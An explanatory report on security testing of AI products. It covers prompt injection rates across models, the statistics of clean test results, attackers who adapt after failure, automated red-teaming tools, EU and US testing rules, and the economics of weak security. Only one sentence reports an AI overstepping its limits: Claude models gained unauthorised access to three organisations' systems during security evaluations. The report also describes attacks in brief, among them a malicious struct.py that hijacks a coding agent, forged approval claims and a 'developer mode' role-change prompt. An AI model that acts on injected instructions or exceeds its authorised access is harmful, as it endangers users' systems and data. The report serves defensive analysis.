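Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when tested as a coding agent but failed in most cases when it operated a computer through its screen. A company that deploys the model in a browser therefore learns little about its risk from the coding result. The Opus 5 result with 15 attempts is also not comparable with the single-attempt figure for Opus 4.5, but the improvement since 2025 is too large for differences between tests to explain.

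Newer models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work. This progress matters because companies often choose a cheap model for routine jobs such as sorting email, where it reads text from strangers. OpenAI's rate of almost 3% for GPT-6 Sol is of the same order as the Opus 5 result in Gray Swan's test.

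One outside attack on a finished product had a much higher reported success rate. According to AI-written summaries in SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Simon Willison wrote in August about an attack on Claude Code, running Opus 5, that reportedly worked 80% of the time. The attack used a zip archive containing a file named struct.py, the name of a standard Python module. When the agent ran Python, Python loaded the attacker's file instead of the standard module.

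The 80% figure is second-hand and may be based on few attempts. It also describes one carefully prepared attack, while the developers' rates are averages over many attacks of varying quality. But an attacker needs only one attack that works. This one relied on how Python finds its files as well as on the model's judgement. The summaries recommend running such agents in a container or virtual machine, with restricted network access and no credentials they can access.

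### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try 300 times to hijack the online shop's assistant and fail every time. The true success rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that the testers missed it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so an assistant that gives way once in a hundred attempts would pass the test roughly one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff for attributing a result to chance, so they give 1% as the 95% upper bound on the success rate. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

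Attackers can repeat an attack that succeeds 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| True success rate per attempt | Clean attempts needed to rule it out | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
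| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

Ruling out an attack success rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, a shop would need about 30,000 attempts, all without a successful attack, and the result would cover only one version of the assistant with one set of tools. An attacker can keep trying by email, which costs almost nothing to send.

The same calculation applies to the browser test of Opus 5. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks is about 2.3%. The result is excellent, but it is also consistent with an attack succeeding in one out of fifty similar scenarios.

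### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that one attempt doesn't affect the next, and that the testers' attacks resemble those the product will face. Published results contradict some of these assumptions.

If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts about 38% of the time and within 100 attempts about 99% of the time. Gray Swan measured lower rates, 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted almost every attempt, so repeated attempts on the resistant ones helped little.

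A security test can badly understate the danger, because an attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the next one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from a related problem, jailbreaks. It reports hundreds of thousands of attempts to get three Anthropic models to break their rules. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised the prompt after each refusal.

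A test with 300 fixed prompts is therefore a poor sample of what a determined attacker will do. Suppose all 300 mention AI or tell the model to ignore its instructions, and a classifier blocks every one. The upper bound of 1% applies only to prompts of that kind, not to an email like Aim's, which read as ordinary instructions to a colleague. A few dozen attempts by a person who studies the responses may reveal more than thousands of automated repetitions, although their result is hard to express as a percentage.

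With many AI products, an attacker can also buy an account, test hundreds of versions of an email on it, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim's security team does not see the failed attempts. The maker of a hosted product, however, can watch for accounts that keep submitting variations of the same attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore argue that security work should make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They recommend repeated cycles in which a red team attacks the product, developers fix the flaws it finds, and the team attacks again. By this standard, a useful test report would state how long skilled testers worked before they succeeded or gave up, and which layers of the product they could reach.

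### When the model changes

Chance and adaptation also make it harder to keep a good result. In ordinary code, developers can check that a repair still works by rerunning a saved attack once as a regression test.

A model update can change the response to every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the reason for the update. An attack saved from an earlier test may still fail after the update, while a slightly different wording starts to work. Because the model's answers to the same prompt vary, a developer has to compare how often an attack succeeds before and after the update, which takes many more runs than comparing single answers.

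Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against the old model and 2% succeed against the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 attempts on each version. At lower rates, a small test can miss the change. If the success rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, there is a 55% chance that no attack will succeed in a 300-attempt test of the new version.

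A new model can improve on one security measure and get worse on another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model was the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, but it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In the shop, hidden text in a web page could be less likely to work, and a customer's message saying "your manager has already approved this refund" could be more likely to.

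Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on the prompt injection tests, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. A developer who tested only prompt injection would have missed this. The refusal tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, so users may not notice a difference.

The maker of the shop's assistant may not control when the model changes, because the model runs on another company's servers. The maker can ask the supplier for a fixed version, if one is available, and repeat the tests before switching to a new one. Checks outside the model, such as a refund limit in the shop's code, don't change when the model does, so their regression tests still work.

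### AI systems as testers

Software makes it easier to run the many attempts a convincing test needs. Microsoft's red team built a tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of attacks, sends them to a product and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it let them test more widely, but they still relied on people to choose risks and design attacks on whole systems.

In 2026, AI agents began to do more of that design. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits other agents before release. It reads an agent's source code and maps its components, including its defences. It uses public vulnerability reports and Claude Code to mark possible weaknesses on the map, then traces routes from where outside text enters to dangerous operations such as running a command.

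For each promising route, AgentLens writes an attack and places it in a realistic conversation of several turns, because an agent may not use the relevant tool until halfway through a task. It then runs the agent with its normal defences on, and counts suspicious code as a flaw only if the attack causes a real security violation.

Lv and colleagues tested five popular open-source software engineering agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Their system found 44 vulnerabilities, an average of nearly nine per agent, and needed about 40 minutes for each. Some let an attacker run code, read files outside the permitted folder or reach private network addresses. Twelve of the reported issues had CVE numbers when the researchers published their results.

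AgentLens found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow. An earlier tool, AgentFuzz, found three, and another, Agent Audit, found none. Agent Audit only examines code, so it can't determine whether a model will call a suspicious tool or whether a defence will stop the call.

The researchers who built AgentLens evaluated it themselves. The share of flaws it missed is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these agents. AgentLens also needs the source code, which outside buyers of commercial products rarely have. Each of the five agents had more than 24,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. If an audit of under an hour finds several exploitable flaws in products that so many developers know, their makers had probably not done a comparable audit.

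General-purpose models have also become good at testing conventional software. Anthropic's Mythos models are versions of its most capable model with fewer restrictions on security work, and only vetted users get direct access. In the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 at almost all the security tasks, including those based on the Firefox browser and the open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic also uses the model in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review.

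The newest version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A program of 100,000 lines might come to about a million tokens. Having the model read it ten times and write a million tokens of notes and test code would cost $120. A thorough search could cost many times more, because an agent may try hundreds of attacks and a person has to check the results. But a small company can now afford a first look, and so can a criminal with access to a similar model.

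In Cobalt's survey, the share of respondents open to fully autonomous penetration testing fell by 20 percentage points to 9%, and 78% of teams reported that automated scanners had missed serious flaws. Cobalt argues that scanners fail on AI products because they send single queries, while many attacks take several turns. That criticism is fair for older scanners, but AgentLens was designed to address attacks that take several turns. Cobalt also sells tests done by people, so it has a commercial reason to doubt automated testing.

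AI models used for security testing need firm limits on which systems they can access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security evaluations.

### Whether repairs keep pace

AI has made flaws easier to find, and the number of new CVEs has roughly doubled since 2025. Repairs have been slower than discoveries. When Alt Security described its AI-assisted search of MCP software in November, many of the flaws it had reported were still unfixed.

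To repair a flaw, someone has to confirm the report, find the cause, change the code without breaking anything, and release a new version, which customers may then have to install. Across all of Cobalt's tests, customers had resolved 52% of findings. The typical organisation fixed 86% of its high-risk findings, which suggests that companies put the serious flaws first. The 38% for AI applications is a clear exception to this pattern.

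AI can also repair flaws, but less reliably than it finds them. Endor Labs tested whether Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, could fix vulnerabilities in real software without breaking it. The model produced working code for 59.8% of the tasks but secure code for only 19.0%. Endor Labs points out that the security tests in Anthropic's launch material mostly measured whether the model could reproduce or exploit flaws. Fable 5.1 later ranked first on the same benchmark, which suggests that repair is improving too, though part of the gain may come from fixes the model recalled.

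A company that buys an AI tester without adding engineers to handle the results may end up mainly with a longer list of known flaws. That is still better than not knowing about them, because the company can switch off a feature or restrict a permission while it waits for a repair. The list would also be useful to an intruder.

The Cyentia Institute found that the best-performing organisations fixed half their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. Both groups started with about the same share of high-risk findings, so the difference arose after the testers had delivered their reports. Organisations with a continuous testing programme were also 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days as those that tested occasionally or only for compliance. Continuous testing may help, but companies that can afford it probably also have more engineers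 to fix the flaws.

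## Which rules require security testing before release

As of December 2026, no general rule in force in the EU, the UK or the United States requires the maker of an AI product to test its security before release. The rules for card payments, medical devices and vehicles apply only to AI products that handle card data or form part of a medical device or vehicle. The EU will come closest to a general duty on 11 December 2027, when the main part of its Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply to software that people install.

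### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, if the expected use involves connecting to a device or network. A coding agent counts as software like any other, because the act does not single out AI. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name, even if someone else wrote the code.

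Annex I of the Act lists the security requirements. A product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with a "secure by default configuration". It must also keep out unauthorised users, limit the parts that outsiders can attack, and reduce the damage from a successful attack. The manufacturer assesses the product's risks to decide which requirements apply, and must justify any omission in writing. The manufacturer must also "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security throughout the support period, which is usually at least five years.

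The Act requires testing before release only indirectly, through its documentation rules. Before placing a product on the market, the manufacturer must compile a technical file that includes reports of the tests it carried out to verify that the product meets the requirements. A manufacturer that tested nothing would have no reports to include. But the Act does not specify a test method or a minimum effort, so the report could come from a month of penetration testing or an hour of automatic scanning.

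The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is not binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), explains that a manufacturer may not use cost, commercial strategy or its own risk tolerance to decide how much risk is acceptable. Riskier products need more frequent tests. Manufacturers must also regularly check whether new threats call for new tests, so rerunning last year's list of hostile prompts would not be enough for a chatbot maker.

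Prompt injection is hard to fit into this scheme. Developers know that a hidden instruction can sometimes take control of an agent, so a strict reading of "no known exploitable vulnerabilities" might ban every agent that reads text from strangers. The guidance suggests a milder reading. According to Orrick, manufacturers don't have to eliminate all risk, but they must reduce it enough to meet the requirements. If the available measures can't do that, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, the maker of an email agent might have to stop it from sending messages without the user's approval.

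### Whether "no known vulnerabilities" rewards not looking

Suppose two companies are about to release similar agents, each with ten exploitable flaws. The first company tests its agent for a month, finds eight of the flaws and has to fix them before release. The second company doesn't test, knows of no flaws and releases on schedule. If the Act required only that products have no known exploitable flaws at release, it would favour the second company.

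Several other duties make it harder for the second company to remain unaware of flaws in its product. It still needs a risk assessment and test reports in its technical file. It must identify and document the product's vulnerabilities, and take care that components from other suppliers do not weaken the product's security, for example by looking them up in public vulnerability databases. It must also publish an address where outsiders can report flaws, which Carroll and Curry could not find at Paradox.ai. Once the company receives a report, it can no longer claim that it did not know about the flaw.

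Most of the other requirements don't depend on what the manufacturer knows. A product that lets strangers read users' files fails the requirement on unauthorised access even if nobody at the company has noticed.

These duties probably remove the incentive to skip testing altogether. They are less likely to stop a company from choosing a shallow test it expects to pass, because in most cases nobody outside the company will read the report before release.

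### Who checks the manufacturer's work

Every manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether its product meets the Act's requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which the product needs to be sold in the EU. For some products, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to examine them.

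| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Everything not listed below | Photo editors, most coding agents | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems, smart-home assistants | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise usually a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | A notified body, or a recognised EU certification scheme |
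| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II |

A product's main function determines its category. A browser with a built-in agent, such as Comet, would probably be in class I because it is still mainly a browser. A coding agent would not move into class I just because it contains a browser component. Most AI products that users install will therefore be in the first category, where the manufacturer signs the declaration "on its sole responsibility".

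In one common procedure, a notified body reads the technical file, examines samples of the product's critical parts, and runs or commissions tests. It must refuse a certificate if the product fails, so it can stop a release, which Microsoft's security advisors could not do when executives overruled them.

Manufacturers can assess their own class I products only if they follow European standards. The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first sets out general principles, and detailed standards for products such as browsers will follow. If the detailed standards are late, makers of AI browsers will need a notified body or a suitable EU certificate. Under the Act, member states should try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December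 2026 to avoid a queue.

For products that manufacturers assess themselves, the main outside check comes after release. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can demand the technical file and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw a product. The fine for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. How much this deters companies will depend on how often the authorities check products.

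Buyers will not learn much more about security testing than they do now. Manufacturers give their test reports to the authorities on request, not to customers, and a notified body may publish its evaluation only if the manufacturer agrees. A CE mark will show buyers that someone has declared the product secure, but not who tested it or for how long.

### Open-source software

Open-source developers who do not make money from their software are mostly outside the Act. Orrick says charging for the software brings it within the rules, and using it to sell other services or requiring users to provide personal data can do so too. An optional paid support contract or a donation link does not.

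The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a documented policy for secure development and handling vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It does not have to test the software before release, and the authorities cannot fine it. If a company offers a free version of an open-source product alongside a nearly identical paid one, it has a steward's duties for the free version and a manufacturer's duties for the paid one.

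IBM's obligations for Langflow would therefore depend on how it makes money from it. If the free version falls under the steward rules, IBM will not have to test it or turn off automatic login by default. A company that builds Langflow into a commercial product would have to do both for that product. A company that sells an application built with the free MCP kits would be responsible for whether strangers can make the application run commands, even if that function came from the kit.

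The exemption protects volunteers, who could hardly afford legal compliance, but it also leaves thousands of organisations running software that nobody was legally required to test before release.

### Hosted services

The Act covers products that users install or otherwise receive. It also covers any "remote data processing" that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. Orrick says the Act usually doesn't cover software that users only reach remotely. The Act also excludes websites that don't support a product's functions. A chatbot used in a browser is therefore generally exempt, but a phone app for the same chatbot is covered, along with the servers it depends on.

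Because of this boundary, the Act might not have covered the flaws in DeepSeek, McHire and Moltbook. McHire and Moltbook were websites, so the Act would probably not have applied to either. DeepSeek also offered a phone app, and the Act would have covered the servers that answered the app's users. But the exposed database held logs, and an app can usually work without a log database, so DeepSeek could have argued that the database was an internal system, which the guidance excludes.

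Other rules partly fill this gap. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) points to NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, and DORA, a regulation for the financial sector. NIS2 requires cloud service providers to manage security risks, but it generally applies only to medium-sized and large companies. The directive regulates the organisation and does not require a security test of each new service.

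Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required organisations of any size that handle personal data to protect it appropriately, which includes regularly testing their security measures where appropriate. Of today's rules, this comes closest to requiring security testing for a hosted chatbot. However, the GDPR doesn't specify which tests to run or require a test report before release, and data protection authorities usually investigate only after a complaint or a breach.

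### Reporting duties and start dates

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act, its reporting requirement, has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and about severe security incidents.

A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw, and details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also inform affected users. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirms that the duty covers products put on sale before the Act's design rules start, and flaws in other companies' components that affect the manufacturer's product.

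These reports do not replace testing. In Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, in *Get Ready*,

 lawyers at the firm Skadden point out that the duty to report does not strictly require a manufacturer to fix the flaw, though reporting it will add pressure to do so. The duty to repair vulnerabilities starts with the main rules in December 2027. Manufacturers also don't have to report a flaw that only well-meaning researchers have found. EchoLeak would not have qualified, since Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it.

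The main rules apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. A version on sale before then is exempt until the manufacturer substantially modifies it. An update counts as substantial if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, or if it increases the security risk. Adding a refund tool to a chat application would probably count. It is less clear whether replacing the model would, because the manufacturer may have to test the new model to find out whether it increases the risk.

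Manufacturers may also release unfinished versions that do not comply, if they label them clearly and offer them only for as long as testing requires. AI companies often call their products "beta" or "preview", but a product that stays in beta for years while paying customers depend on it would not fit this exception.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets security requirements, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or marks exams, and AI safety components of certain regulated products. Such systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and inputs designed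 to make a model err.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics defined in advance, and to ensure the systems meet the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. This duty is more explicit than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act, and it also covers hosted systems. For most of the listed high-risk uses, though, providers assess their own systems.

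These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A product like McHire, which includes a personality test, would probably count as high-risk if a European employer used it. Its maker would then have to test its security from December 2027, even though the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover websites.

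A product such as a recruitment program that an employer installs on its own computers can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration shows this, the law also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. The manufacturer's risk assessment must then cover attacks such as data poisoning. As a rule, the manufacturer follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, but manufacturers of important and critical products can't use this to avoid a stricter check under the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue more guidance on how the two Acts interact.

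The AI Act also requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. This requirement has applied since August 2025, but it doesn't cover the databases and tools that other companies connect to those models.

### Liability when something goes wrong

The EU's Product Liability Directive does not require testing, but it makes some untested products more expensive for their makers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including hosted software, as a product. To claim compensation, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

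Under the Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, so it cannot use this defense for an easily discoverable flaw that it never looked for. This makes the Directive a useful complement to the "no known vulnerabilities" rule.

The Directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A leak of private information is not enough by itself. If an agent deletes someone's family photos after reading a hidden instruction, that person could have a claim, but applicants whose addresses leaked from a site like McHire would have to rely on data protection law. Businesses can't claim under the Directive, so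 a deployer's protection depends mostly on its contract.

### The European standard and the UK code

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025 and offered it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI (2025) announced the first version that April, with 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items. It became a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, though one of its definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code".

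Principle 9, on testing, requires developers to test before release and operators to test before deployment. It only recommends using independent testers and sharing the findings. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks the requirements and "should" marks the recommendations.

A "shall" in EN 304 223 is binding only on companies that claim to follow the standard. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that obligation did not apply to software companies.

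The standard can still become binding through a contract. A hospital could require a chatbot supplier to comply with EN 304 223 and sue if the supplier skipped the tests. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms. But Principle 9 doesn't specify how long a test should last, which layers it should cover or what result counts as a pass, so a careful buyer would need to add those details.

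Developers and operators must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so a company can't rely entirely on the results in the model's system card. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass that information on to users. If suppliers followed these rules, deployers would face fewer unknown weaknesses.

EN 304 223 lets operators consider the cost of a security control and their own "corporate risk tolerance", whereas under the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers cannot use either to set the required level of security. Following the standard also doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, because only standards the EU has formally recognised for that purpose do.

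### United States

For a few years, the US government required something close to testing before release from companies that sold it software. In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain signed statements from their software suppliers. Suppliers had to attest that they followed certain secure development practices from NIST's framework, including using automated tools or similar processes to check for vulnerabilities before each release. The rule also covered cloud software, most of which is outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

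OMB withdrew this requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, criticising the process as burdensome and more focused on compliance than on security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still ask for the statement, so a supplier could face a strict demand from one agency and none from another. The statement was weak evidence because the supplier usually assessed itself, but a false one could have had legal consequences.

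A 2025 OMB memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test AI before deploying it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum calls such AI "high-impact" and requires test conditions that reflect its real use. An agency that can't inspect the supplier's code or model can test the product by sending it queries and studying the answers. The tests are mainly meant to show whether the AI works as intended and what harm its mistakes could do. A benefits agency could therefore meet the requirement by testing accuracy thoroughly, without checking whether one claimant can open another's file.

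A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Early access helps officials find out what a model can do, such as attack other people's computers, but it would not reveal that a product built with the model has a database with no password.

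No U.S. federal law requires AI companies in general to test the security of products they sell to the public. Many American companies will still have to follow the EU's rules, which apply to any manufacturer that supplies software there.

### A hosted chatbot and a downloadable agent

Suppose a start-up with ten employees sells two products to customers in the EU. One is a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions on a website. The other is an agent that customers install on their laptops, where it reads files and runs commands. Both use a model that another company hosts.

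| Rule | Hosted chatbot | Downloadable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting, since September 2026 | Not covered | Must report exploited flaws |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties, from December 2027 | Not covered | Must assess risks, test and keep reports |
| NIS2 | Usually exempt because the company is small | The same |
| GDPR | Must protect personal data and, where appropriate, test the protection | The same, for data the start-up handles |
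| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15, from December 2027 | Only for a high-risk use, such as hiring | The same |
| Product Liability Directive | Liable for some kinds of harm | The same |
| EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| US federal law | No general duty to test | No general duty to test |

Stricter rules for the agent make sense because its permissions are more dangerous. But the chatbot might store the names, addresses and orders of a million shoppers, and the start-up can release it without compiling a technical file or a test report. If the start-up later offers the chatbot as a phone app, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the app and the servers it needs, even though the data and most of the code are the same.

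The Act also excludes cloud services that the manufacturer is not responsible for developing, which probably means it excludes a model rented from another company. The start-up's risk assessment must still cover what could happen if the model follows a hidden instruction, because the agent on the laptop would run the resulting command. The start-up can test the agent as a whole without access to the model's inner workings.

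### The case for a general duty to test

A general duty would require every company to test an AI product's security before releasing it, whether users install it or open it in a browser. The best argument for this duty is that the people harmed by a flaw often had no say in whether anyone tested the product. Job applicants, for example, did not choose McHire and could not have asked to see a test report. Even a business that buys an AI product can rarely find out what its maker tested. The EU's rules don't specifically require companies to test many hosted products before release, and these are the hardest products for outsiders to inspect.

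Small companies have reason to worry about the cost. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy" and objects especially to having to provide free security updates for at least five years. Elemans says this period restarts whenever someone buys a particular version of an app, but that seems to overstate the burden, since the Commission's guidance does not count later downloads of the same version as placing a new product on the market. The Act also offers small companies simpler paperwork and lower assessment fees, and it exempts the smallest from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

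These concessions reduce the administrative cost but not the cost of the tests, which depends on how much testing the law requires. A port scan would have found DeepSeek's open database, and a tester with two accounts could have found McHire's missing check in minutes. Many start-ups could not afford the three months of specialist work that Aim spent on Copilot. A reasonable rule would require cheap tests of every product, and more testing of products with access to more data or more powerful tools. A company's number of employees is a poor guide to how much testing its product needs. Moltbook had no large company behind it, yet it exposed 1.5 million agent tokens.

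Critics also expect companies to treat compulsory tests as paperwork, and OMB gave a similar reason for withdrawing its rule. Paradox.ai had passed audits and commissioned penetration tests before two researchers guessed a password, which supports the critics' concern. If a law required only that companies test their products, many of the tests would probably be shallow.

The law could instead name results that a test must establish, such as that one customer cannot read another's records and that unauthorized users cannot get into any database. It could also require the company to publish who did the testing, how long they had and which layers they could access, without revealing unfixed flaws. Companies could still test badly, but buyers and regulators would notice more easily. The Cyber Resilience Act goes partway by requiring test reports, but it keeps them from buyers.

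The third difficulty is that test results become outdated as the product and its model change. A rule requiring a full penetration test before every change would delay security fixes as well as new features, and could leave users less safe.

A company can automatically check permissions, default settings and open ports each time it changes the code. The law could require new tests with hostile text only when the model, its tools or its data change. The Act already combines regular tests with a new assessment after a substantial modification, and under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers need not repeat tests for parts the modification doesn't affect. A company could release an emergency repair after a short test of the repaired part and run the longer tests afterward.

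The case for a basic duty to test is therefore much stronger than for a uniform, expensive one. The cheap checks would have caught several of the worst exposures, and few companies could credibly claim they can't afford them. For prompt injection, a law can require a company to make a serious attempt to address it and to limit what the agent may do, but it can't require a test that proves the agent safe, because no such test exists.

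## Why AI products are released with weak security

The tests that would have exposed the worst leaks were cheap. Paradox.ai, for example, could legally have tried common passwords on its own login page. The lack of a legal duty to test therefore doesn't explain why companies skipped these tests. Researchers have proposed several other causes, each of which explains some cases better than others.

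### What a company gains by releasing early

The classic economic account of weak security is Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does.

Anderson started from the fact that software markets tend to produce one big winner, because a program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. A company that arrives early with a flawed product can therefore beat one that arrives later with a sound product. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational in such markets. Strict security can also drive away the developers a platform needs, because it gives them more work. He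 used this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had so little security.

Buyers don't correct the problem because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if two AI assistants look equally safe, the maker that spent three months testing its product can't charge more for it.

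The people who could prevent a loss may not be the ones who suffer it. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

The points about buyers and losses fit AI closely. Outsiders can't verify most of the defences that agent makers claim, and the job applicants whose details leaked from McHire were not its customers. The point about a single winner fits less well. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied support MCP, and nine explicitly let customers choose between models from different providers, so switching may be easier than it was with Windows. Each answer also uses computing power, so each extra customer adds more than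 a negligible cost. Anderson's remark about developers fits Langflow's automatic login very well.

Incentives can change, however. In 2002, Microsoft stopped work on Windows despite strong incentives to ship early, after worms had made some customers reconsider its products.

Buyers of AI feel pressure too. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67% of the 3,700 business and IT decision-makers surveyed had felt pressed to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called their concerns "extreme" but said their organisation had overridden them to keep up with competitors and internal demand. That is about 530 people if the fraction applies to everyone surveyed, or about 350 if it applies only to those who felt pressed.

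TrendAI, the part of Trend Micro behind the survey, sells AI security products. "Have felt pressured" could also refer to a single occasion, and there is no matching figure for other software, which managers have surely felt pressured to approve too. The survey is decent evidence that many people who approve AI already have doubts about it, but it can't show that the pressure is worse than for other software.

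### Skills and ownership

Some developers may not know what to test. Before products built on large language models became common, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) about protecting machine-learning systems from attack. Most were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and all but two had built their systems with existing toolkits or another company's service.

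Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied developers with much less support in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*. They interviewed 28 people in China who build and release agents alone or in small groups. Only one had a background in security or privacy, and only one brought up prompt injection unprompted. Most thought the main security risks were false answers and harmful content. One developer described how a viewer typed "developer mode" and told an AI presenter that it was a cat, and the presenter began to meow.

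Nine of the 28 independent developers interviewed said they put security off until their product had grown or faced a real threat. Ten placed much of the responsibility on others, such as the platforms they used. Six added no server-side protection because they assumed that reputable services were secure. The developers consistently left out formal risk assessments and automated security tests. The sample is small, but the developers volunteered for the interviews, so others may be even less careful.

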